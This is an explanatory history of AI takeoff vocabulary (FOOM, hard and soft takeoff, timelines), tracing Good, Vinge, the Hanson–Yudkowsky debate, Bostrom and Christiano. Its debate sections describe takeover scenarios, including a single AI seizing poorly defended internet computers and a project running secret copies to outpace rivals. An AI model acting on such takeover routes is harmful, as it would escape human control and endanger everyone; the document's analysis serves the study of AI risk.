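# How the terms FOOM, hard takeoff and timelines moved from forums into AI company and government statements

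## What did "intelligence explosion" and "hard takeoff" mean before 2008?

In discussions of AI's future, a takeoff is the passage from AI about as capable as a human to AI that far exceeds any human. People call it hard if it is sudden and soft if it is gradual. FOOM, a sound-effect word, means a very rapid takeoff, usually of one system that improves itself. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over it on a blog in 2008. Timelines are forecasts of when some level of AI will arrive. These terms developed on mailing lists and blogs in the 1990s and 2000s, and some now appear in AI companies' strategy papers and in testimony to legislators.

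Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans, though some writers set a higher bar. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Most of these writers have in mind a mechanism called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI's gains in ability produce its next gains. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites Yudkowsky in 2001 for that term and applies it even where humans still do almost all of the work.

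### Good's argument

The idea is older than its names. Alan Turing remarked in 1951, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, reprints, that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip us. The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. In a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he said that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. The version that everybody quotes comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it runs as follows:

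1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile" enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

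The fourth step is the one to doubt. A machine can design a better machine and still find each improvement harder than the last. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a 2019 model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues that makes the missing premise explicit: capability grows at a rate that depends on the capability already there, and one parameter governs the returns. With A for capability and φ for that parameter, a simple form of the idea is

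dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

so that the proportional growth rate is A^φ. If φ is negative, that rate decays towards zero as A rises. If φ is zero, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. Only if φ is positive does A run off to infinity in a finite time, namely 1/(φA₀^φ) from a starting level A₀. Good's first three steps can hold in all three cases. And in this equation capability keeps rising without limit even when φ is negative, so machines could leave humans far behind without anything that deserves the name of an explosion.

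In a note to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science, but he gave no number of days or years. He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and more economical design. After that, he expected medicine and other pressing fields to make giant strides every month. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

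He wrote that if the machines communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. He did eventually want a single machine, under the control of the United Nations, so that machines would not fight each other. He also said machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

### From "runaway" to "takeoff"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, brought Good's argument to a new audience in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He quoted Good's paragraph and gave the name Singularity to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point past which our models of the world stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The essay called the process a "runaway" and never used the word "takeoff", but it contained most of what people later meant by a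 hard takeoff. The old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye", the triggering event might surprise even the researchers involved, and the post-human era might begin a day or two afterward, or a month or two. AI was only one of the four routes Vinge described, along with computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

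Enthusiasts of nanotechnology, life extension and machine intelligence discussed the subject in the same terms on the Extropians mailing list. Finney (1996) described the Singularity as "runaway intelligence" in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*. In *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, Yudkowsky (1997) thought the final transition could take "considerably less than two weeks" if there were protein-synthesis machines on the Web.

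In May 1998, members of the list argued about how fast the transition would happen, and raised most of the points that came up in the later debate. In *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, Clemmensen (1998) contrasted his own scenario, the "spike", with the "swell" that Anders Sandberg preferred. In the spike, one person or at most a few start the transition, which takes days or weeks and ends with a single superintelligence. In the swell, a large part of the research community or even all of society starts it, and it takes perhaps a decade and probably ends with many superintelligences.

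Clemmensen thought the two views differed mainly over the mechanism. A spike requires a technique that amplifies intelligence enough for the amplified intelligence to find the next such technique quickly. On the swell view, each new technique gives a modest gain, and the next problem still needs a laboratory full of specialists. He conceded that history favoured the swell, since movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all amplified human intelligence without setting off a spike. His own side answered that history is no guide to an event that can happen only once, which dismisses the evidence against a spike without giving a reason to expect one.

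The earliest use of "takeoff" in this sense found so far is from 12 September 1998, though the list's large archive may well hold older ones. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, wrote that enhancing human intelligence has "a relatively long takeoff time" because it needs a two-stage cycle in which technology improves minds and those minds then improve the technology. An AI that improves itself has a one-step cycle. He did not explain the word, perhaps because his readers already knew it or because the metaphor was clear enough.

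### Vinge's hard and soft takeoff

Four days later, the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" appeared on the list in a message from Vinge, during a debate that Hanson had organised. Hanson had invited thirty-four people, including Good, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to comment on Vinge's idea (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, and an open discussion on the Extropians list followed from 6 to 20 September.

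Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, reduced his thesis to two statements: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and it would bring forms of progress that are harder to understand than past ones. Neither statement mentions speed. He then divided the future, "for planning purposes", into three cases: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. He did not define "hard" or "soft", but said many different mechanisms could produce either. He saw a "high possibility" that AI would lead to a hard takeoff. He thought intelligence amplification, meaning humans made smarter by their tools, might develop slowly and then turn explosive. In the Metaman scenario, named after Gregory Stock's book about humanity and its machines as a single organism, he thought the takeoff would probably be very gentle.

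If he had to bet, he would have ranked "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first. He would have ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third.

Fine-grained distribution refers to computing spread over very many small connected devices. Vinge's 1993 essay had described how, with networked processors embedded everywhere, our artefacts as a whole could seem to have suddenly woken. The hardest takeoff on his list, and in his view the likeliest, therefore had no single machine at its centre and no laboratory that owned it, so "hard" did not yet mean one AI. Vinge did not necessarily expect many separate minds, though, because in the same essay he allowed that a large network might wake up as one entity. Good's phrase "matter of definition" also applies to whether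 such a network is one mind or many.

In a 1998 debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson complained that Vinge's concept seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans. Hanson wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would arrive and how fast the changes would follow, but that these opinions were not part of the concept and Vinge would not defend them.

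The nearest thing to a real argument for explosive growth that Hanson could find was Yudkowsky's. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that the researchers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

after which computing speed is infinite. Hanson objected that hardware had never behaved like this. Humanity had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time, and few people would expect twice as many chip designers to halve it. Damien Sullivan, another participant, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why that loop gave exponential growth but not why it should be explosive. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series as an illustration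 of positive feedback and had never offered it as a technical argument. His own forecast rested on his confidence that he could build such an AI, given enough computing power and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The Singularity would then follow in somewhere between one hour and one year.

I find Hanson's side of this exchange stronger, within its limits, because although the loop exists, nobody in the debate showed that its returns were high enough.

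Vinge first gave durations for "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff" in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference (Vinge, 2005). He said a soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and has no obvious precursors. A six-month transition fits neither description. His example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which the new intelligence is biological, so his definition still did not require AI, let alone an AI that rewrites its own code.

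The lack of warning worried him as much as the speed. He compared the onset to an avalanche or an earthquake and thought it was quite possibly beyond rational planning. He imagined it as a side effect of an innocent experiment or as the climax of an arms race. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be hopeful about a hard one.

### A pair in regular use

By then others were using the words less loosely than Vinge. In a 2004 blog post, *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, the software entrepreneur Brad Templeton complained that "singularity" was a poor name for a continuous path. A commenter called Brian Atkins replied that the change might be quick enough to deserve the name if "some form of rapidly self-improving process" drove it. In such a "hard takeoff", people could look back and point to "75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". The time scale is Vinge's,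 but the self-improving process is an addition.

Templeton returned to the problem in *Better word than "singularity"* (2008), a post with comments from March of that year, some months before the FOOM debate. He proposed "The Takeoff" because people who studied the area already spoke regularly of hard and soft takeoffs. He used the metaphor to convey leaving the ground for a whole new realm, with sudden acceleration.

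No evidence has turned up that the futurists borrowed "takeoff" from the economist Walt Rostow, who made "take-off" famous in 1960 as a name for the start of self-sustaining industrial growth. Neither Vinge's message nor the posts by Finney and colleagues mention Rostow, although growth rates were the topic Hanson most wanted to discuss. More recently, daveshap claimed in *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined* that Yudkowsky coined "fast takeoff" in the early 2000s. That may be right about the exact phrase, but people were already using the metaphor by 1998.

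### Four claims in one word

A person who predicts a hard takeoff may be making any of four claims:

- Speed: the passage from human-level AI to far superhuman AI takes little time.
- Discontinuity: capability jumps well above what past trends would have predicted.
- Locality: one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, where otherwise many would advance together.
- Mechanism: a particular process drives the change, usually recursive self-improvement.

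None of these implies the others. Sullivan's example of chips that help design chips has the mechanism but no unusual speed. Growth that follows the equation above with a positive φ eventually becomes very fast, but it need not be discontinuous, since anyone who had fitted the curve correctly would have predicted it. Vinge's phrase "without obvious precursors" describes something close to discontinuity but weaker, because a change can lack obvious warning signs if nobody was measuring the right thing.

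Later writers often conflate the four. For example, *AI takeoff*, an article on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of the later discussion took place, says that an AGI's rise will probably come through recursive self-improvement. It defines a hard takeoff, "or an AI going 'FOOM'", as one that is abrupt and local and lasts minutes, days or months. By that definition, the scenario that Vinge thought most probable in 1998, a very hard takeoff spread over countless small processors, would hardly count as a hard takeoff.

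## What did FOOM mean in the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate?

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could suddenly become powerful enough to take over the world. They wrote on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with some of their comments. In a post on 18 November, Hanson took them to agree that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, would more likely than not arrive within a century, and was already worth thinking about. The largest disagreement he could find was over the chance that one hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful "suddenly and without warning". He put it below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

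Speed, discontinuity and locality are all packed into that one event. The mechanism is missing from it, and the mechanism is where Yudkowsky began.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky thought of intelligence as optimisation, meaning the ability to hit a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. If you rearrange a car's atoms at random, you will almost never get anything you could travel in, so a process that reliably produces cars must be doing a lot of optimising. Natural selection and human thought both optimise in this sense, so he could compare them.

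Yudkowsky then separated the process that does the optimising, which he called the meta level, from the things it produces, the object level. Natural selection produces cats, but cats do not improve natural selection. People produce science, and each discovery opens the way to others, but their brains have the same parts as when people invented farming. In rare cases a product does change the process. Sex changed how evolution searches, science changed how people think, and change came faster afterwards. Even so, he thought science had changed the brain only shallowly.

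Yudkowsky argued that an AI that understood its own design and could rewrite it would have no such protected level, because it could also improve the part of itself that looked for improvements. He therefore would not extend Hanson's growth curves past the arrival of such an AI. The curves describe a world in which human neurons always run at the same speed, and he thought that if engineers' minds ran a million times faster, technology ought to advance faster too.

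Yudkowsky argued that the speed-up from self-improvement depends on how strongly each improvement helps the AI make the next one. In a hurried comment that he and Hanson reprint, he said that an AI which feeds much of its output back into its own efficiency will follow a curve that is flat below a certain threshold and "FOOM" above it. One flat case he had in mind was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules for finding ideas but eventually stopped making progress. Another was an optimising compiler, which turns source code into faster machine code. It can compile its own source code, but the resulting compiler, though faster, produces the same code as before, so a second pass gains nothing.

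In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought a fast, local increase in capability was likely at some point, with "fast" meaning weeks or hours rather than years or decades. This figure is unlikely to have come from a calculation. Two weeks earlier he had told Hanson that it had never occurred to him that his view of optimisation ought to produce quantitative predictions. He wrote that it could support "Things should speed up here", but not the claim that a doubling time should halve.

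The argument so far also gives no reason why one project should be alone at the front. Yudkowsky knew this. In a post from June 2008 he had written that whether such an AI would need to cooperate with its equals was "a separate topic", and Hanson replied that the theory had as yet no implications for how unequally people would share the gains. Yudkowsky offered some reasons in comments that November:

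- AIs with very different designs would vary more in how well they performed, and would have fewer standards in common.
- An AI that turns its output into further ability can stretch a small lead into a large one.
- Projects with different values, each hoping to reach a "Holy Grail" first, have less reason to share than Douglas Engelbart had when he showed other scientists the computer mouse.
- One AI might take over the poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defend them against the others.

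These are plausible, but most of them concern competition and security, and they could be false even if everything he said about self-improvement were true.

### Hanson's case

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It builds tools that help it build better tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

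The closest real case Hanson knew was Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to improve the tools with which people improve computers, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without becoming radically more productive even at making tools. Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools. Yudkowsky found the comparison with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought the feedback loop in Engelbart's laboratory was much weaker, because better tools did not change the engineers' brains.

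Hanson expected fast change. He counted perhaps four sudden jumps in growth rates: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the next jump resembled these, the transition would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to every month. An economy that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold in a year. He gave a probability of a quarter to a half that the pattern would not continue roughly as before.

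Hanson doubted that one project would keep the gains to itself. He listed conditions that make the best competitor in a race much better than the rest, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that hold the leader back, such as leaks of information, shared standards and the need to buy from other firms. The first living things left no trace of any rivals, but early farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads, which Hanson attributed mainly to other people being able to copy them. He later restated the point more carefully in *Foom Debate, Again*, saying that past jumps were only a "weak" guide to the next one, but that people had shared the gains more and more equally over the last three. Many dozens of factors that affect growth had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times. He therefore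 thought it unlikely that one more factor, an AI's ability to change its own design, would cause another such jump.

Counting factors this way is a reasonable place to start, but it treats them all as alike. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the ability to redesign a mind is an ordinary factor, and Hanson's three cases cannot settle that question.

Hanson described his own scenario in a post called "Emulations Go Foom". An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to talk and do that person's job. He wrote that dozens of groups would try to build one once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The leader would probably not be much more than a year ahead. It would cut the cost of its emulations, first in large steps and then in many small ones, and start selling them when they became substantially cheaper than human workers.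 Rivals would learn from leaks, the whole economy would speed up, and the leader's owners would become fantastically rich but would not rule anyone.

Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, thought Hanson underestimated what a leader could do with copies. He argued that a project could scan a few loyal experts, run millions of copies of them at high speed, all with the same aims, and set them to work on better emulations. The copies would form a cartel more cohesive than any in history. A government could do the same in secret, since governments had previously kept technical secrets for more than a few months. Hanson called Shulman's comments "crazy paranoid rants" and replied that people chosen for their wages and sanity are unlikely to be fanatically loyal, that even twins fight, and that this technology was no more winner-take-all than others that lower costs.

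A year's lead matters much more in Shulman's scenario than in Hanson's. In an economy growing at 3% a year, a project that is a year ahead of its rivals may be only slightly better than they are. If a project could double its ability every month on its own, a year's lead would make it thousands of times more capable. Hanson's scenario avoids this because the fast growth begins only after the leader has started to sell and others have started to copy. In Shulman's, it begins inside the project while it is still closed to outsiders. Much of the argument about locality therefore depends on which order is right, and neither man had much evidence about that.

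Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated locality in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, in June 2011. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that those who moved first in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had controlled of theirs, and Hanson argued against it. Someone could have accepted everything Yudkowsky said about speed and still voted with Hanson. By Hanson's account, the audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards.

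### How strong does the feedback have to be?

The growth equation from the discussion of Good's argument shows what the case for an explosion depends on. Write I for an AI's ability, set it to 1 at the start, and put k in place of 1 + φ:

dI/dt = I^k

A larger k means stronger feedback. When k is not 1, the solution is

I(t) = [1 + (1 − k)t]^(1/(1 − k))

and when k is 1 it is e^t. The three curves look like this:

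| Time | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |

The last curve goes to infinity at t = 2. No real machine can do that, so the equation must stop applying earlier, when the AI runs short of chips, electricity or anything else that greater intelligence can't supply. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody in the debate had measured k.

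At t = 1, these systems would have abilities of 2.25, 2.7 and 4, which are hardly different enough to alarm anyone. The curve with k = 1.5 has no break, but its last stretch would look like one to anyone who did not know the equation.

The equation also doesn't specify how long a unit of time is in days or years. One unit is the time the AI would need, at its starting speed, to gain as much ability as it had at the start. If that is ten years, the explosion takes twenty years, and if it is a day, the explosion takes two days. Predicting an explosion in "weeks or hours" therefore requires knowing how fast the AI improves itself at the beginning, even if k is large.

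Yudkowsky illustrated the feedback loop with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed, a graph of its distance over time is a straight line. If its speed were proportional to the distance already covered, the graph would be an exponential curve. Yudkowsky needed a stronger loop than this to get an explosion, and he thought he had one because human technology was already accelerating before anyone used it to improve itself.

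To illustrate Yudkowsky's threshold between flat and FOOM, suppose each improvement makes 0.9 further improvements possible on average. One improvement leads to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total, and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1 instead, each round is larger than the last, and the fiftieth alone contains about 117 improvements. A small change in this average therefore separates the two outcomes. In a comment during the debate, Yudkowsky described a soft takeoff as a keyhole, because only a narrow range of the speeds at which an AI might improve would look gradual to a human, and he saw no reason why the AI should land in that range.

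This argument is weaker than it looks. The returns could change as the AI improves, and rapid growth could slow when the easy discoveries run out. The process could also stay on a human time scale because somebody has to build the factories and run the experiments. Some readers at the time accepted that improvement would eventually be much faster than humans could manage, but asked why the climb to the first genius-level AI could not happen at human speed.

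A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] AI Go Foom*, a LessWrong thread that later reopened the discussion, illustrated the problem of returns with a simple model. Each step up in intelligence needs a new insight, and the time to find it is the insight's difficulty divided by the AI's intelligence. If difficulty and intelligence both rise in a straight line, every step takes equally long, and there is no explosion. If intelligence rises in a straight line but difficulty doubles at every step, going from level 10 to 11 takes about 100 units of time and going from 20 to 21 takes about 52,000, so the AI would keep improving but hardly anyone would notice.

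Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection. He said natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors' brains and does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each further gain. This is evidence against the worst case, but it covers only the stretch from something like a chimpanzee to us. Others in the thread pointed out that the rate of gain may change above the human level. They also doubted that the pressure was constant, since cleverness is more useful when everyone around you is clever.

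Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the rest of history. He took it to mean that changes at the meta level cause the biggest jumps in growth, and objected that farming and industry had raised growth rates by about as much as the arrival of humans had. He also said writing could hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Yudkowsky replied that his theory was not that simple. He said that meta-level changes were rare, and that an object-level discovery could be huge if it opened up enough others. That answer is fair, but if either kind of change can produce a large jump, we can learn little from past jumps about what recursion would add.

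Yudkowsky took up the problem again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report that he and Hanson include in their book. He now called the central question "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking an AI can do after using its thinking to obtain more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. He discussed human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs, and argued that evolution in particular was evidence against steeply diminishing returns. He also wrote "agency" rather than "agent" to include well-coordinated groups, so the explosion in the report did not have to occur in a single mind.

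The report did not estimate k or anything equivalent. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return curves formally, so that people could see which ones history had already ruled out. This was a good proposal, but in making it he admitted that nobody had done this yet. His evidence had another gap. Evolution had improved brains, and engineers had improved chips and chess programs, but in 2013 no AI put much of its own ability into improving itself. Researchers who model automated AI research have recently tried to fill this gap with data.

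### Where the word came from

Wiktionary's *foom* entry calls the word "imitative" and gives its older meaning as the sound of a muffled explosion, quoting a 1983 description of two engines starting. Readers of AI discussions often took the capitals for an acronym. In July 2011, a reader asked on the talk page of LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* what the letters stood for, since everyone in the debate used the word as if its meaning were known. An editor answered that it was shorthand for "a hard takeoff intelligence explosion". Until then, the wiki's FOOM link had led to the article about the debate. The editor pointed it to the article on the intelligence explosion instead, which made the nickname of a disputed thesis a synonym for Good's much older idea.

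The earliest use in this sense found so far is the title of Hanson's post "AI Go Foom", from 19 November 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky's book dates the post to 10 November, but that must be wrong, because the post begins by quoting another that Hanson wrote on 18 November. The LessWrong thread about the post gives the 19th. A later post, "Emulations Go Foom", dates from 22 November, as *[SEQ RERUN] Emulations Go Foom* confirms. Yudkowsky used the word in a comment under "AI Go Foom" and wrote "Life Go FOOM" in a comment on another of Hanson's posts from 19 November. Neither man explained the word, so one of them may well have used it earlier, in conversation or in a post that nobody has found.

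The first known use of "foom" comes from Hanson, the sceptic. Yudkowsky had not yet stated his main argument in a form that Hanson could attack, so Hanson lost patience and summarised it for him. In Hanson's summary, a machine can rewrite all its own code, its growth rate rises as it gets smarter, and a single computer might go "in a few days" from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

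The meaning of FOOM began to shift within days. In Yudkowsky's reply, it described the shape of a curve. Three days later, Hanson applied it to emulations, where change is fast and affects the whole economy but no project pulls far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky joked that "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity," and objected that emulations were "just more of the same but faster" and not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

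In the December post that gave the time scale of weeks or hours, Yudkowsky defined FOOM as being "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and able to deliver quickly the technical advances that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology. This definition describes how capable the AI is at the end of the process, a level that a machine might also reach after forty years of steady work by thousands of laboratories. The same passage uses "fast" and "local" as separate terms, so he may have meant FOOM to cover only how capable the AI became. Readers complained that the definition was strange, and most of them went on using the word for the process.

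They also disagreed about the process. Some used FOOM only for recursive self-improvement and used "hard takeoff" for any very rapid change. Others called any very rapid change a FOOM. Wiktionary now defines a foom as a sudden increase after which an AI system becomes extremely powerful. That definition includes speed, and perhaps discontinuity, but not self-improvement.

### What each side changed later

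Hanson's position changed very little. His 2014 blog post *I Still Don't Get Foom*, which LessWrong Wiki lists among the sequels to the debate, responds to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Hanson found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and that growth might become much faster as a result. But he did not accept a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes from losing to a single human to overpowering everyone within weeks. In his view, intelligence is an average over many abilities, each dependent on many separate pieces of software. He expected that a project that improved a few pieces would usually sell them and would need to buy the others. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, held in September 2019, he still thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into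 AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later.

Hanson's argument is vulnerable if a few general methods can replace the many pieces. Yudkowsky believed he had seen this happen in 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and within days surpassed the versions that had learned from human experts. Human players' accumulated knowledge, which on Hanson's view should have been hard to replace, turned out to be unnecessary. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, and that winning at it with a simple method does not show that a simple method can do everything. Both points seem right, because AlphaGo Zero made it less safe to assume that expertise always needs many hand-made parts but provided little evidence about whether one project could pull ahead in every field at once.

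AlphaGo Zero also did not rewrite its own learning algorithm, which its designers had fixed in advance, yet it became superhuman at Go. By 2021 Yudkowsky was saying that an AI might become dangerous without any cycle of self-redesign, if its ability climbed steeply as developers gave it more hardware or training time. He also said his model did not determine how fast that climb would be. This was a significant concession, because in 2008 his main reason for expecting speed had been the loop in which a mind improves its own ability to improve. Without that loop, he needed another reason to think the climb would take weeks.

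Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might work if it resembled the human brain, offered one in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a post whose subtitle refers to a "brain in a box in a basement". He defended most of the original scenario: a small team, not much computing power, and a passage from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time. He agreed that this did not require recursive self-improvement. His argument goes roughly as follows:

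1. Large language models will not become superintelligent. A different kind of AI will, one that learns more as a brain does.
2. The human brain shows that such a learning method exists, and that it can run on little power. The method is probably fairly simple.
3. Language models were useful early because they imitate what people have written. An AI that has to work everything out for itself has no such head start, so it will look like a toy until it is nearly able to understand the world as people do.
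4. By that time most of the work is done. Byrnes guessed that between zero and thirty person-years of research would separate a system that seemed irrelevant from a superintelligent one.

Byrnes's argument depends mostly on the third step, which explains why nobody would see the change coming and why a small team could finish before the large companies took an interest. He thus keeps the claims of speed, discontinuity and locality but gives up the mechanism FOOM was famous for.

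One objection is that new machine learning methods have usually worked badly at first and improved over years as many people tuned them and ran them on larger computers. A promising toy system would attract imitators, and the companies with the most hardware would soon be ahead of the team that invented it. Byrnes can answer that the system would not look promising until very late, but that answer depends on his guess about person-years, which has no track record. The brain is also weaker evidence for a short project than it seems. It shows that an efficient learner is possible, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it, and a child needs many years to learn what an adult knows. Software could learn faster than a child, though how much faster is unknown.

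His first step is the easiest to dispute. If language models can do most of the research, the new method would arrive in a world that already had very capable AI and many machines searching for this kind of breakthrough. The last stage might then be even quicker, but it would no longer start unnoticed in a basement.

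## How did "slow takeoff" come to mean something very fast?

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration instead of calling them "hard" or "soft". He defined a takeoff as the period from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence, which is "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, thought these definitions seemed to match common usage. But from 2018, "slow takeoff" also meant a forecast in which the world economy doubles in four years and then doubles again in one.

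### Bostrom's clock

Bostrom's categories keep only speed from the four claims that FOOM combined. He cared about speed because it determines who has time to act. In a slow takeoff, governments can respond to each development, and engineers can test weaker systems before they build stronger ones. In a fast one, nobody has time to do much, so a great deal depends on which project has the AI. Locality therefore matters again, as a consequence of speed. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought people should take moderate and fast takeoffs seriously.

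The categories have gaps. Two weeks is too long for "days" and too short for "months". The starting point is also vague, since AI overtakes people at some tasks years before others and may not become human-level on any particular day. And if people use AI to become more capable, the level of "contemporary humanity" rises too.

Bostrom explained what sets the speed with a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, O is optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system), and R is recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). If a fixed team of engineers supplies the effort and R stays the same, intelligence rises in a straight line. If the AI supplies most of the effort, O grows with I, and intelligence rises exponentially.

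This is close to the equation for the FOOM debate, dI/dt = I^k. If O = I^a and R = I^b, then k = a − b, where a describes how much a smarter AI adds to the effort and b describes how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Separating the two helps because people can agree that an AI would put a lot of effort into improving its own design and still disagree about whether the remaining problems would get much harder.

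Like that equation, Bostrom's doesn't specify a time scale, although his categories depend on one. In the simplest case, O equals I and R is constant. If R is ten years, the AI's ability doubles about every seven years and takes 69 years to grow a thousandfold, which might be a slow takeoff. If R is nine hours, ability doubles about every six hours and grows a thousandfold in under three days. Both curves have the same shape and neither contains a jump, so a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense can be smooth.

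### Christiano's economy

In "Takeoff Speeds", a February 2018 post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he expected a slow takeoff. He called a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling.

Christiano chose economic output because he thought it was a good indicator of the other changes AI would bring, including large military advantages. His disagreement with people who expected a fast takeoff was mostly about the period before superintelligence. They imagined that the world would still be much like it was in 2018, except that somebody would be about to gain a decisive advantage. He thought merely "very powerful" AI would come first and push growth to something like 50% a year, and that incredibly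 powerful AI would follow some years later, in a world that had already changed greatly.

Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so a slightly worse AI should exist earlier, and that it should have almost as large an effect. If so, AI transforms the economy before anybody builds a superintelligence. He therefore wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner.

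A four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19% a year. In Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, whose figures end in 2019, world output doubled fastest in the 15 years to 1977, when it grew by a little under 5% a year. Christiano's slow takeoff starts with growth about four times as fast as that, and then the economy doubles in a year. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano once described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

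The word "slow" makes sense here only because Christiano compares each doubling of output with the one before it. An economy that doubles in four years and then in one is therefore having a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo used historical estimates to check whether the world had ever had a takeoff faster than slow by this standard, looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though the records are sparse. That doubling was probably faster than "slow" even though it took 6,000 years. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify.

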